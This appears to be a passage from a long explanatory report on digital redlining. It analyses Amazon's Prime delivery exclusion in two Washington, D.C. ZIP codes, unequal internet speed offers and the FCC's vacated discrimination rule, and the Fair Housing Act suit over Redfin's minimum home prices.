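Detecting this exclusion required comparing delivery times. A list of served ZIP codes, like the one Bloomberg's reporters used in 2016, would not have shown it, because Prime was still available in both 20019 and 20020.

### Delivery times before and after

The attorney general's figures give the share of Prime packages that arrived within two days of checkout.

| Area | 2021, before the exclusion | 2023, after it |
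|---|---|---|
| ZIP code 20019 | Over 72 percent (both ZIP codes together) | 25 percent |
| ZIP code 20020 | Over 72 percent (both ZIP codes together) | 24 percent |
| Whole District | Lower than in 2023 | Over 74 percent |

These figures are better evidence of cause and effect than the 2016 maps. The maps compared different neighborhoods at one moment, so any other difference between those neighborhoods could have explained the gap. The District compared the same two ZIP codes at different times. Their racial makeup, incomes and street layout would have changed little in two years, so they are unlikely to explain a fall from 72 percent to 25 percent.

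The citywide rate rose between 2021 and 2023, which is evidence against a general slowdown in deliveries, for example from a shortage of drivers. To estimate the effect of a decision, economists use a method called "difference-in-differences", which subtracts the change in places the decision did not affect from the change in places it did. The rate in the two ZIP codes fell by about 47 percentage points. If the citywide rate had risen from, say, 70 percent to 74, the estimated effect of the exclusion would be a loss of about 51 points, because without it the two ZIP codes would presumably have improved along with the rest of the city. The office gave no citywide rate for 2021, so the exact effect is unknown, but 47 points is a reasonable minimum because the citywide rate rose.

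The two ZIP codes were therefore at most a few points behind the city in 2021, and may have been ahead of it. When Amazon used its own trucks, it could deliver there about as quickly as anywhere else in Washington.

Two annual figures cannot show whether the decline began in June 2022 or some months earlier, but monthly figures would. Some other change limited to these ZIP codes could also have slowed deliveries, but it would have to be a large one, and Amazon's change to its delivery practices is an obvious cause. Kelley Drye's *DC AG Sues Amazon for Failing to Deliver Prime Membership Benefits* (2024), a law firm's summary of the case, notes that the company did not dispute making that change.

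Amazon responded that since 2022 it had delivered nearly 1.5 million Prime-eligible products to members in the two ZIP codes within two days. This is compatible with the District's figures. If members ordered 4.5 million packages evenly over four years, they received about 3.4 million from the start of 2022 to the end of 2024. If the 2021 rate of two-day delivery held for the first six months and the 2023 rate after that, about 1.1 million of those packages arrived within two days. Amazon counted products rather than packages, so an average of 1.4 products per package would be enough to reach 1.5 million.

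The before-and-after figures measure what the exclusion did to delivery times. They cannot explain why Amazon chose these two ZIP codes.

### Attacks on drivers as a reason

Amazon said it had acted "for the sole reason of protecting the safety of drivers". Nantel spoke of "specific and targeted acts" against people delivering Amazon packages in the two ZIP codes, and Kelley Drye mentions reported carjackings in its summary. Amazon also said it had offered to work with the attorney general to reduce crime there.

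Driver safety is a more serious justification than the cost of a van route, because a carjacking is far worse than a late package and a company has duties to the people who drive for it. The attorney general's office accepted that companies may legally change their operations to protect employees, but objected that Amazon had not told its customers.

Nobody publicly tested whether the danger was great enough to justify the exclusion. A test would require the number of attacks per 100,000 deliveries in each ZIP code and a record of whether Amazon withdrew its trucks from every area with a similar attack rate. Amazon's statement, as quoted by ABC News, includes neither. The safety explanation would look much weaker if Amazon had kept its trucks in an equally dangerous, mostly white area, but would hold up if it had withdrawn them from every area with a similar attack rate. Even then, the burden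 might still fall mainly on Black neighborhoods, since crime rates can be a proxy for race.

The outside carriers kept delivering throughout, so the streets were passable. Part of the risk may have shifted to UPS drivers and mail carriers. Amazon could argue that attackers were targeting its own drivers, so using other carriers would lower the total danger. That is plausible but would also need evidence.

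Amazon may also have excluded a larger area than necessary. If 48,000 members were nearly half the population, the exclusion covered roughly 100,000 people. Attacks on drivers may well have clustered on certain streets or at certain hours. Nantel said that Amazon had adjusted "delivery routes and times", which suggests it could make narrower changes. Sending trucks only in daylight, or avoiding only the most dangerous blocks, might have protected drivers with less harm to members, but either would have been harder to run than a rule covering two whole ZIP codes.

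### Why the District sued for deception

The District sued under its Consumer Protection Procedures Act, which prohibits misleading consumers and withholding important information. Its first main claim was that Amazon had led people in the two ZIP codes to believe they would get Prime's advertised two-day shipping, so that existing members kept paying and new ones signed up. Its second was that Amazon's representatives had misled members who complained by telling them that slow deliveries were "never on purpose" or implying that each delay was a one-time problem outside the company's control.

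The press release does not mention race, although the chief of the office's Civil Rights & Elder Justice Section worked on the case. The District did not say why it left out discrimination, but deception was probably much easier to prove. The main evidence of deception would be what Amazon told its customers and what it knew at the time. A discrimination claim would have depended on Amazon's motive or on whether driver safety was a sufficient justification, and the main federal statutes do not cover package delivery.

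Amazon's main defense was that it is "always transparent" with customers, because they see an estimated delivery date while they shop and again at checkout. This is a fair answer to a complaint that Amazon misled someone about a particular order, but a weaker one to a complaint about the membership. According to Smart Cities Dive, the District claimed that Amazon did not disclose the limits on fast shipping until after people in the affected ZIP codes had joined. Members also cannot learn from an estimate for one order that every later order will be slow for the same reason. The defense does not answer the second claim, since a member who saw the estimate and then asked about the delay could still have received a false explanation.

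The attorney general's office sued Amazon for deception, and by the office's own account of the law, the violation was keeping the change secret. If Amazon had told members in June 2022 that its trucks would no longer deliver to them, the same slow deliveries would probably have been legal under that law. The case therefore left open whether it is discriminatory to give two mostly Black ZIP codes slower service for the same fee. Amazon said that calling its practices discriminatory or deceptive was "categorically false".

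### A similar suit in Washington State

Consumer-protection law has also been an uncertain remedy. In December 2024, Prime subscribers brought a proposed class action against Amazon in federal court in Seattle. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), Alamaze King and four other plaintiffs said that Amazon had stopped using its contractors' delivery vans in their ZIP codes without telling them. ConsumerAffairs' *Judge dismisses another Amazon 'late delivery' lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs called the practice "digital redlining", a phrase the District's press release did not use.

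In October 2025, Judge Kymberly Evanson doubted whether differences in delivery time between ZIP codes amounted to an unfair practice, according to Law360's *King et al v. Amazon.com Services LLC*. She pointed to data suggesting that packages sometimes take more than two days wherever the buyer lives. She dismissed the suit on March 6, 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Defeats Prime Two-Day Delivery Deception Consumer Suit*, 2026), but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

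According to Top Class Actions (2026), the judge reasoned that the plaintiffs had not identified any promise about how often two-day delivery would happen, or any advertisement promising it more often than they received it. They also had not specified which statements they saw, or whether those statements were why they joined. Some still subscribed despite knowing about the slower deliveries, which made it harder to argue that the deception had caused their loss. ConsumerAffairs notes that a court in a different suit over late deliveries relied on Amazon's terms of service, which call delivery dates "estimates" unless the company marks them as guaranteed.

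The objection about frequency is strong. A company that advertises two-day delivery for millions of items has not clearly promised it for any particular share of orders, and even in the rest of Washington, D.C., about a quarter of packages took longer. The objection about people who kept subscribing is less convincing as a measure of harm, because Prime has other benefits and a member with few shops nearby may find even slow delivery worth paying for.

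The ruling does not show that the District would have lost, because it applied Washington State's statute and concerned details missing from the plaintiffs' complaint. The District also had stronger facts, with a measured drop in two named ZIP codes and the replies Amazon's representatives gave when members asked about it.

### The settlement

Schwalb announced the settlement on October 1, 2026. *DC AG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026), a post on the Washington blog PoPville, reprints the announcement. Amazon agreed to return $7.25 million in Prime fees and pay the District $1 million in penalties. According to the announcement, "safeguards" will also allow customers to make informed decisions about their memberships if Amazon introduces delivery exclusions again.

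Schwalb's office says affected residents will get back nearly half of the fees they paid during the exclusion, which implies total fees of about $15 million. If 48,000 people had each paid $139 a year from June 2022 to April 2026, they would have paid about $25 million, and the $7.25 million in refunds would be less than a third of that. People who joined or left partway through, discounted memberships and limits on who qualifies could explain the difference. Divided among 48,000 members, the refunds come to about $150 each, slightly more than one year's fee.

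Amazon had ended the exclusion in April, 16 months after the District sued and about six months before the settlement. The lawsuit may have prompted this, or the streets may have become safer for drivers. In 2016, Amazon agreed to end its exclusion of Roxbury within a week of Bloomberg's report. Residents and politicians could see the Roxbury exclusion on a map, while Prime members in D.C. ZIP codes 20019 and 20020 could see only that their own packages were late.

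Under the settlement, Amazon can withdraw its trucks from the two ZIP codes again if it follows the new safeguards. Members would then have to decide whether the slower service was still worth the fee.

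## Internet speeds offered at the same price

Internet providers also charge some neighborhoods the same price as others for slower service. In October 2022, The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, published an analysis of more than a million offers from AT&T, Verizon, CenturyLink and EarthLink. Within a city, each company charged nearly the same price for its basic plan at every address, but speeds varied. In 35 of the 38 cities where the reporters could make the comparison, the slowest offers went disproportionately to poorer areas.

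The National Digital Inclusion Alliance, an advocacy group, named this practice "tier flattening" in 2018. Comparing prices alone does not reveal it, because the price is the same for everyone.

### How the reporters collected the offers

Each company's website has a tool that lets shoppers look up the plans available at an address. For The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022), reporters wrote programs to query these tools directly. Princeton researchers had used the same method in 2020 to show that providers were overstating their coverage to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications.

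The reporters started with more than 12 million addresses from public lists and matched each to its census block group. They then sampled 10 percent of the addresses in every block group, replacing any that the company did not serve. Between April and October 2022 they made 1.6 million queries in 45 cities, which produced 1.15 million offers. They kept the cheapest plan at each address and recorded its advertised speed, but did not test the lines.

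They called an offer slow if its download speed was below 25 megabits per second (Mbps), the FCC's minimum for broadband at the time. Their top category began at 200 Mbps, enough for several video calls at once.

The reporters chose these four companies because early checks suggested that they practiced tier flattening. Comcast did not offer different speeds at the same price, and Charter's basic offers were all in the top category. The study therefore cannot show how common the practice is across the industry.

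### What a uniform price hides

CenturyLink offered 200 Mbps for $50 a month at one address and 0.5 Mbps for the same price at another address in the same city. The price per Mbps was 25 cents at the first address and $100 at the second, 400 times as much. A one-gigabyte file would take 40 seconds to download at the first address and almost four and a half hours at the second.

| Company | Usual price of the basic plan | Slowest and fastest basic offers | Highest price per megabit as a multiple of the lowest |
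|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | $55 | 0.768 and 300 Mbps | 398 |
| CenturyLink | $50 | 0.5 and 200 Mbps | 400 |
| Verizon | $40 | 1.5 and 300 Mbps | 205 |
| EarthLink | $50 or $60 | 3 and 100 Mbps | 33 |

These multiples compare the extremes of each company's offers, so they exaggerate the typical difference. They also count every megabit equally, although going from 0.5 to 25 Mbps changes what a household can do online far more than going from 200 to 225 Mbps. The share of addresses with slow offers is a better measure, and The Markup used it for its main comparisons.

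People at addresses offered slow speeds usually could not get faster service by paying more. AT&T, CenturyLink and Verizon sold faster plans only where the basic plan already provided at least 200 Mbps.

### Who got the slow offers

The reporters sorted each city's addresses into four equal groups by the median income of their block group, and again by its share of non-Hispanic white residents, then compared the top and bottom groups. Where digitized HOLC maps existed, they also compared areas graded D with those graded A or B. They counted a gap only if the shares of slow offers differed by at least 5 percentage points.

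| Areas compared | Cities with a raw gap | Cities with an adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest incomes | 35 of 38 | 26 of 38 |
| Smallest and largest white shares | 21 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| HOLC grade D and grades A or B | 22 of 22 | 13 of 22 |

Some of the raw gaps were very large. In Oklahoma City, AT&T made slow offers to 53 percent of addresses in the lowest-income areas and 7 percent in the highest-income areas. It made slow offers to 51 percent of addresses in the areas with the smallest share of white residents and 11 percent in those with the largest. In Kansas City, Missouri, AT&T made slow offers to 68 percent of addresses in areas graded D by HOLC and 12 percent in areas graded A or B. An overlap with the HOLC grades cannot show that the maps caused the gap.

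The method could detect speed gaps only within a city. The reporters dropped Baltimore and New York from the comparison of Verizon's offers because speeds hardly varied within either city. In Baltimore, 99 percent of the offers were slow, and in New York, 99 percent were in the top category. By this measure, a company that leaves a whole city on old lines appears to treat its neighborhoods equally, as Amazon did in Seattle by serving everyone.

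### What the adjustment does

The Markup calculated the adjusted gaps with logistic regression, which estimated the probability of a slow offer from an area's population density, number of competing wired providers, and share of households that already subscribed to broadband. The reporters then estimated how much that probability still differed between, for example, poor and rich areas that were alike in those three respects.

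In Omaha, the adjustment reduced a racial gap of more than 31 points in CenturyLink's offers to almost zero, and competition was the stronger predictor. In Virginia Beach, it widened the income gap in Verizon's offers. The Markup concluded that the disparities remained "in most cases". This is true of income and HOLC grade but not of race, since the adjusted racial gap reached 5 points in fewer than a third of the cities.

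The remaining racial gaps may partly reflect income. The reporters ran separate models for income, race and HOLC grade, so they did not hold income constant when they measured the racial gaps.

Adjusting for existing subscriptions may cause the opposite error and understate the gap. Few households will pay $55 a month for less than 1 Mbps, so low subscription rates are partly a result of slow offers. Treating those rates as an independent business reason removes some of the gap that the companies' earlier decisions created. Adjusting for subscription rates changed the income and racial gaps more often than adjusting for either of the other two factors. Because the two errors work in opposite directions, the adjusted figures could be too high or too low.

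### Why copper remains in some neighborhoods

Tier flattening is most common among companies that sell DSL, internet service over copper telephone lines. Speeds on copper fall as the line gets longer. To offer hundreds of megabits per second, a telephone company usually has to lay fiber-optic cable. Fiber is expensive to install, and the company recovers the money only as customers pay their monthly bills.

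Suppose it would cost a company $100,000 to install fiber on each of two streets of 100 homes. Each new customer brings in $360 a year after running costs. If the company expects 40 customers on the first street, it will earn $14,400 a year there and recover its money in about seven years. If it expects 20 on the second, it will need about 14 years. A company that wants its money back within ten years will build only on the first street. If poorer households are less likely to subscribe, this rule will favor richer streets even if the company uses no data on income or race.

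Housing density affects the costs in the same calculation. If the homes are twice as far apart, the company needs about twice as much cable to reach the same number of customers.

A uniform price also gives AT&T less reason to upgrade its network. A household paying $55 for copper service would pay the same for basic fiber, so AT&T gains little from upgrading it unless the household buys a faster plan or costs less to serve. Much of the gain has to come from winning customers from cable companies or keeping customers who might switch to them. This fits a finding by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which The Markup cites, that AT&T upgraded to broadband speeds almost exclusively where it faced competition.

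Slow offers can create a feedback loop by keeping subscriptions low, which makes the neighborhood look like a poor place to invest. Slow service is also harder to fix than the gap in Amazon's delivery area. Amazon began serving Roxbury within days, but a fiber network takes years to build.

The cost of fiber can explain why the second street still has copper, but not why its residents pay as much as people with a far faster connection, because a company could cut the price of copper service without installing fiber.

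### The companies' replies

None of the four companies disputed charging the same price for different speeds. The Markup's *See the Neighborhoods Internet Providers Excluded from Fast Internet* (2023) reports that those that replied denied deliberately giving marginalized areas worse deals. Lumen, CenturyLink's parent company, called the accusation of redlining "offensive" and the method "deeply flawed", but did not identify a flaw. EarthLink did not respond. It leases lines from other companies, including AT&T and CenturyLink, so its offers largely follow the pattern of those companies' networks.

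Verizon referred questions to USTelecom, an industry association, which defended the uniform price. Marie Johnson, a senior vice president there, said that fiber can be hundreds of times faster than older networks, but those networks do not cost hundreds of times less, and copper can be more expensive to maintain. This is a good objection to the price-per-megabit figures, because most of the cost of running a line does not depend on its speed. But the association gave no cost figures, so it is unclear whether costs justify charging the same price.

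AT&T had already defended its decisions about where to build to the FCC. "Household density, not median incomes, drives these deployments," it wrote. It also cited "lagging adoption rates", especially among low-income households. The second explanation gives income an indirect role, because a company that builds where it expects more subscribers will tend to avoid areas where fewer people can afford the service.

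AT&T objected mainly that the study ignored help for poorer customers. The federal Affordable Connectivity Program, which ran out of money in 2024, paid $30 a month toward eligible households' bills, and AT&T said that combining this with its own low-cost plan could make service free. The subsidy made service more affordable but did not make copper lines faster. The Markup also cites a report that only about a third of eligible households in 30 large cities had enrolled, and that more than half of those were using the money for mobile service.

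AT&T also suggested that averaging in its faster plans would have narrowed the disparities, but it supplied no figures. It sold those plans only at addresses that had at least 200 Mbps. Including the faster plans would narrow the difference between fast and slow addresses only if those plans provided fewer megabits per dollar than the basic plan.

### An academic audit that included cable

The Markup left out the large cable companies, which reach almost every block group in major US cities. Many households with a slow offer from AT&T could therefore have bought faster service from a cable provider. Fortune's *Internet providers are giving poorer, less white U.S. neighborhoods worse connectivity* (2022), which republished the investigation, describes people with the worst deals as "denied the ability to participate in remote learning". That goes too far where cable was available, because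 households there had one fast provider but lacked a second.

*Decoding the Divide* (Paul, Gunasekaran and colleagues, 2023) covered plans from three cable providers and four telephone companies for 837,000 addresses in 30 cities. By then, some providers had begun blocking direct queries like The Markup's, so the researchers wrote a program that clicked through each provider's website as a shopper would. The two projects were not wholly independent, because the researchers had given The Markup technical help.

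The academics compared plans by "carriage value", the megabits per second a customer gets for each dollar of the monthly price. A plan that offers 100 Mbps for $50 a month has a carriage value of 2.

Like The Markup, they found large differences within cities, with good and bad deals clustered in different neighborhoods. Carriage value varied by as much as 600 percent within a city. Fiber was more common in higher-income block groups. Both studies support the view that providers invest less in poorer areas.

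The two studies report different results on race. Paul and colleagues found that racial composition, considered independently of income, did not correlate with where companies had laid fiber. The Markup's raw gaps are consistent with this finding, because investment that follows income will also produce racial gaps in cities where Black and Hispanic residents have lower incomes. The finding suggests that income explains much of the racial pattern, but the studies covered different cities and outcomes, and an average over 30 cities can hide a racial gap in a few of them.

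The audit also found no correlation between fiber and population density, considered independently of income, which is nearly the opposite of what AT&T told the FCC. The Markup's results are more favorable to AT&T on this point, since density was the factor that most often changed the gaps between HOLC grades.

Cable companies offered up to 30 percent more speed per dollar in block groups where they competed with fiber than where they had no major rival or competed only with DSL. A neighborhood where the telephone company has not installed fiber may therefore also get less speed for the same price from the cable company.

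Audits like these depend on providers showing their offers online. Some providers, such as Brightspeed, instead ask shoppers to call, according to *Robust and Extensible Measurement of Broadband Plans with BQT+* (2026), which describes a newer version of the academics' tool. For these providers, an outsider can confirm that service is available but cannot compare speeds or prices.

### The FCC's digital discrimination rule

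Congress passed the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act in 2021, before either study came out. The act made it US policy that subscribers should have an equal opportunity to buy service of comparable speed and quality on comparable terms within a provider's service area, as far as is technically and economically feasible. It also required the FCC to write rules against "digital discrimination of access" based on income, race, ethnicity, color, religion or national origin. The evidence of unequal internet offers is strongest for income, which most US discrimination laws do not cover.

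The FCC voted three to two in November 2023 to adopt its rule, which prohibited both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The agency had found "little or no evidence" that intentional discrimination was holding back access, so Commission staff had little reason to expect many disparate treatment cases.

If the FCC found that a policy had unequal effects, the company had to prove that "genuine issues of technical or economic feasibility" justified it. The company could do so partly by showing that no less discriminatory alternative was reasonably achievable. Members of the public could file informal complaints, and the FCC could open its own investigations and impose fines. The rule also applied to contractors, infrastructure owners and anyone else who affected broadband access.

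Commissioner Brendan Carr, who voted against the rule, warned of "potentially unbounded liability" for companies that had not meant to discriminate. Nathan Simington, the other dissenter, objected that companies can usually justify a disparate impact by showing a legitimate business interest, whereas this rule would make providers sacrifice profit. For example, the company would have had to convince the FCC that building on the street where fiber takes 14 years to pay for itself was economically infeasible, not just less profitable than building elsewhere.

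### The Eighth Circuit's decision

Industry groups sued, arguing that Congress had prohibited only intentional discrimination. Public-interest groups defended the rule but also sued over parts they considered too weak, including the lack of a formal complaint process. The cases began in six federal appeals courts, and a lottery sent them all to the Eighth Circuit.

On May 6, 2026, three Eighth Circuit judges unanimously struck down the whole rule in *Minnesota Telecom Alliance v. Federal Communications Commission*, relying mainly on the wording of the 2021 law. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under federal laws on employment, age discrimination and housing, which contain phrases that refer to consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect". The broadband law has no such phrase, and the judges read "discrimination" that is "based on" a trait to mean intentional discrimination.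 They did not have to defer to the FCC's interpretation, because the Supreme Court had ended that requirement in 2024.

One precedent fits this reasoning poorly, because the Supreme Court has also allowed disparate impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that lacks the key phrase. The judges acknowledged this, but said that a neighboring section and later amendments to the housing law provided other evidence of what Congress meant.

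The FCC also argued that Congress would hardly have told it to consider feasibility if the law covered only intentional discrimination, which seemed to be rare. The judges replied that costs can still matter when investigators infer a company's motive from indirect evidence. For example, a company's decision not to build fiber in a neighborhood is weaker evidence of bias if the fiber would clearly have lost money there.

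The judges also held that the rule covered too many kinds of organization. They considered these two faults central to the rule, so they struck down all of it, including its ban on intentional discrimination. They did not decide whether the FCC could impose fines under a narrower rule.

Carr, by then the FCC's chairman, welcomed the decision in the agency's *Carr Applauds Decision Overturning Biden-Era ‘Digital Equity Rules’* (2026). According to Community Networks' *Another Blow to Digital Equity*, the FCC had never used its authority against digital discrimination. As a result, nobody knows how the feasibility defense would have worked or whether the rule would have changed any provider's offers.

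The ruling means the FCC must start over, as Casper (2026) reported, because the 2021 law still requires it to adopt rules. It does not appear to have proposed a replacement as of early December 2026. A new rule would have to focus on intent, so gaps like those in Oklahoma City would be at most indirect evidence of a violation. But because the law lists income, a provider that deliberately avoided low-income neighborhoods when laying fiber could still face a claim of disparate treatment. A provider that ranked the same neighborhoods by expected subscriptions probably would not face such a claim.

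## Redfin's minimum home prices

The Fair Housing Act, unlike the broadband law, allows claims over unintended discrimination. In October 2020, the National Fair Housing Alliance and nine other fair housing groups used it to sue Redfin, an online real estate brokerage. Redfin refused to serve homes priced below a minimum that varied by area. The groups alleged that this policy excluded far more homes in nonwhite neighborhoods than in white ones. Redfin replied that its agents could not make a living from the cheapest homes. It settled for $4 million in 2022 without admitting it had broken the law.

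### How the policy worked

Redfin's website lets people search the homes for sale in the areas where it operates, but the service Redfin offered depended on the home's price. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Violation of the Fair Housing Act* (2020) describes three levels of service. For more expensive homes, Redfin offered one of its own agents. Sellers paid a 1.5 percent commission, subject to a minimum fee, and buyers received an average refund of $1,500 where state law allowed it. For some other homes, Redfin referred customers to a partner agent at another firm, without either discount. For homes below the lowest price threshold, Redfin offered no service, and its website displayed a notice that it could not show the property "due to our minimum price limit".

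Redfin's minimum prices varied within metropolitan areas. In June 2020, a home in the city of Chicago had to cost at least $400,000 to qualify for a Redfin agent, while $275,000 was enough in neighboring DuPage County, which is mostly white. The minimum was $700,000 in Detroit and $250,000 in the surrounding suburbs.

People at Redfin set the minimums and the website applied them. The groups also alleged that Redfin sometimes refused homes priced above the minimum, and did so more often in nonwhite areas. In 2018 it excluded some districts at any price. On one day that December, Redfin offered no service for 1,509 of the 4,800 homes listed in the Chicago region's mostly nonwhite ZIP codes because of their "area". It excluded no homes in the mostly white ZIP codes for that reason.

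### How the groups measured the gap

Between 2018 and 2020, the groups recorded which service Redfin's website offered for homes in ten metropolitan areas. They used census data to compare ZIP codes where at least 70 percent of residents were non-Hispanic white with ZIP codes where at least 70 percent were not. The table gives their results for June 2020, except for the Long Island figures, which are from August.

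| Area | No service, nonwhite ZIP codes | No service, white ZIP codes | Redfin agent, nonwhite ZIP codes | Redfin agent, white ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 36% | 8% | 9% | 58% |
| Chicago | 53% | 5% | 11% | 55% |
| Detroit | 80% | 18% | 2% | 40% |
| Kansas City | 58% | 14% | 7% | 53% |
| Long Island | 74% | 29% | 0.5% | 27% |
| Louisville | 90% | 14% | 0% | 66% |
| Memphis | 75% | 15% | 2% | 29% |
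| Milwaukee | 94% | 37% | 0% | 37% |
| Newark | 49% | 11% | 10% | 53% |
| Philadelphia | 64% | 12% | 21% | 65% |

The gap is in the same direction in all ten areas, and most of the percentages are based on hundreds or thousands of homes. The evidence is weakest for Louisville, which has only 31 homes listed in its nonwhite ZIP codes.

Some of the ratios calculated from these figures are less reliable because they depend on very few homes. Newsday reported the groups' finding that homes in white areas of Long Island were 55 times as likely to get Redfin's best service. Only three of the 610 homes in the nonwhite ZIP codes got it, so three more would have halved the ratio. In Kansas City, the same ratio fell from 69 to 7 in a year and a half, largely because the number of homes getting the best service in nonwhite ZIP codes rose from 3 to 16.

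The groups measured raw gaps without comparing homes of the same price, and they left out ZIP codes with more mixed populations. In HousingWire's *Redfin settles Fair Housing Act lawsuit*, a Redfin spokesperson said the company's 2021 analysis had found that, at equal prices, its employees were more likely to serve neighborhoods of color than extremely white ones. The statement included no figures.

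### What a price cutoff does

Suppose two neighborhoods each have 200 homes for sale. The two sets of homes are identical, but those in the second neighborhood sell for 25 percent less because lenders avoided the area for decades. Prices range evenly from $200,000 to $400,000 in the first and from $150,000 to $300,000 in the second. A brokerage that refuses every home under $225,000 will turn away 25 homes (12.5 percent) in the first and 100 (50 percent) in the second.

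As with Amazon's delivery areas, a cutoff turns a moderate difference into a much larger one. But the brokerage treats homes of the same price alike, so a comparison at equal prices would find no gap. Such a comparison can show whether a company treats neighborhoods differently for reasons other than price, but not the effect of using price, which was the groups' main complaint. Redfin's 2021 analysis and the groups' figures could therefore both be correct.

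The result changes if the minimum varies by area. If the brokerage keeps a $225,000 minimum in the first neighborhood but sets $270,000 in the second, it will turn away 160 of the second neighborhood's homes, or 80 percent. A $250,000 house will then get service only in the first neighborhood, so price alone no longer explains the difference. The brokerage could also close the gap by keeping $225,000 in the first neighborhood and setting the second's minimum 25 percent lower, at $168,750, to match its lower prices. It would then exclude 12.5 percent of the homes in each.

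Redfin's minimum home price was higher in Detroit than in its suburbs, which widened the gap. The Real Deal's *Service divide at forefront of Redfin discrimination suit* (2022) cites a former agent who described a similar difference within Chicago, saying Redfin served listings above $225,000 in the South Loop but not comparable properties in Woodlawn, which is more racially diverse.

The groups also alleged a feedback loop. If Redfin declines to show a home, fewer people see it, it takes longer to sell and its price may drop, which puts more of the neighborhood's homes below the minimum. The complaint does not measure this effect. It is probably small for any one brokerage, since sellers can hire another, but it would grow if many firms used similar minimums.

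### Redfin's defense

Glenn Kelman, then Redfin's chief executive, emailed employees on the day the suit became public. In the email, which Redfin posted online, he said that the Fair Housing Act lets a business choose its customers and areas for legitimate reasons such as price. He wrote that Redfin had not found a way to sell the cheapest homes and still give its employees "a living wage" and benefits such as health insurance, and that the company had never made an annual profit in its 16 years as a brokerage.

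The basic arithmetic supports him. A 1.5 percent commission is $6,000 on a $400,000 home and $1,500 on a $100,000 home, and the second sale may take an agent just as long. The groups answered that Redfin already protected itself with minimum commissions of $2,000 to $6,500. That is a good answer for sellers, who paid the minimum directly, but a weaker one for buyers. When the commission on a purchase was small, Redfin's rule only let it keep the buyer's refund and did not increase the commission.

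The need to pay a living wage does not explain why Redfin's minimum price was $700,000 in Detroit and $250,000 just outside it. Redfin may have had a reason, such as too few agents in the city or more sales that fell through, but Kelman did not address the difference in his email. The groups argued that distance could not be the reason, because areas without service bordered areas with full service or lay inside the same city. As of January 2022, Redfin had not filed a formal response to the complaint, and it settled three months later, so no court examined its costs.

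### The 2022 settlement

The settlement, filed on April 29, 2022, ended the practice of offering no service for some homes. RESPA News' *Redfin settles redlining lawsuit* (2022) says this commitment lasts five years, while the National Fair Housing Alliance (2022) said the agreed changes would last at least three years after an initial period. Of the $4 million, $1 million was for programs to expand homeownership.

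Redfin could still use price to decide whether a customer got one of its employees or a partner agent. But it had to give buyers in mostly nonwhite regions the same chance of getting an employee as buyers looking for "homes of the same price" in mostly white regions of the same market. It also agreed to build a system that would alert it when price thresholds were higher in nonwhite regions than in white ones. Local managers needed a director's approval to draw or redraw a service region.

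These terms deal with minimums that vary by area but do little about the effect of a single minimum. In the example above, a $225,000 minimum for both neighborhoods would meet the equal-price requirement, but four times as many homes in the second neighborhood as in the first would still go to partner agents. A separate commitment partly addressed this problem. According to Newsday, at least 11 percent of Redfin's new buyer customers each quarter had to be seeking homes below a target price in certain counties. The targets on Long Island were $500,000 in Nassau County and $400,000 in Suffolk County.

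Redfin continued to reject the comparison with redlining. In a statement quoted in GeekWire's *Redfin will implement internal fair housing monitoring system*, a spokesperson called price "the only fair and objective way" to decide which homes to serve, because Redfin's fees depend on the price.

### How a disparate-impact claim works

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, a Dallas nonprofit argued that Texas had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black city neighborhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Court limited these claims by requiring plaintiffs to identify a policy that caused the statistical gap. It also said the law should remove only barriers that are "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary".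 The Redfin complaint used all three words.

The usual three-step procedure comes from a 2013 rule by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD made such claims harder to prove in a 2020 rule, then largely restored the 2013 rule in 2023, according to Financial Services Perspectives.

1. The plaintiff proves that a specific practice has a discriminatory effect, or predictably will.
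2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

The groups had strong evidence for the first step, since Redfin gave the minimum price as the reason for refusing a home on its own website. Redfin could have objected that it did not cause the low prices, but the groups could have replied that it chose to refuse homes because of them.

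To meet its burden, Redfin would have had to show, with figures, what a sale cost and why it could not serve homes below each minimum. Covering an agent's wages is clearly a legitimate interest, but it would have been much harder to prove that a $700,000 minimum in Detroit was necessary.

Suppose Redfin had proved that each listing cost it $5,000. At a 1.5 percent commission, it would lose money on any home that sold for less than about $333,000. It could refuse those homes, or charge a minimum fee of $5,000 and let sellers decide whether to pay it. The seller of a $200,000 home would then pay 2.5 percent. Newsday puts the average commission in New York at 5.11 percent, usually split between two agents, so a traditional listing agent would receive about the same amount. The minimum fee would cover Redfin's costs and exclude fewer people, which makes it a plausible less discriminatory alternative.

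A minimum fee would work less well for buyers, because Redfin's commission on a purchase was a share of the price. The obvious alternative was to refer buyers to a partner agent, who does the work and pays Redfin a fee if the sale goes through, so a cheap home costs Redfin little. The settlement adopted this approach for homes that had previously received no service.

### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

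In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. An executive order can change which rules agencies keep and which cases they bring, but it cannot repeal a law or overrule the Supreme Court. HUD said in September 2025 that it would prioritize claims of intentional discrimination. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules on federally funded programs, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

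On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed deleting all its disparate-impact rules, including the three-step test, arguing that courts should decide how such claims work. The rule was still a proposal on April 27, when *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) described its likely effects.

Even a final rule would not end these claims. *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (Kelly, 2026) explains that the liability rests on court precedent, so housing companies would still have to check their policies for discriminatory effects. Private groups can therefore still bring a case like the one against Redfin, but without HUD's test they would have to rely on earlier decisions, which may differ between courts. They may also get less federal help, such as the HUD grant that paid for part of the Redfin investigation.

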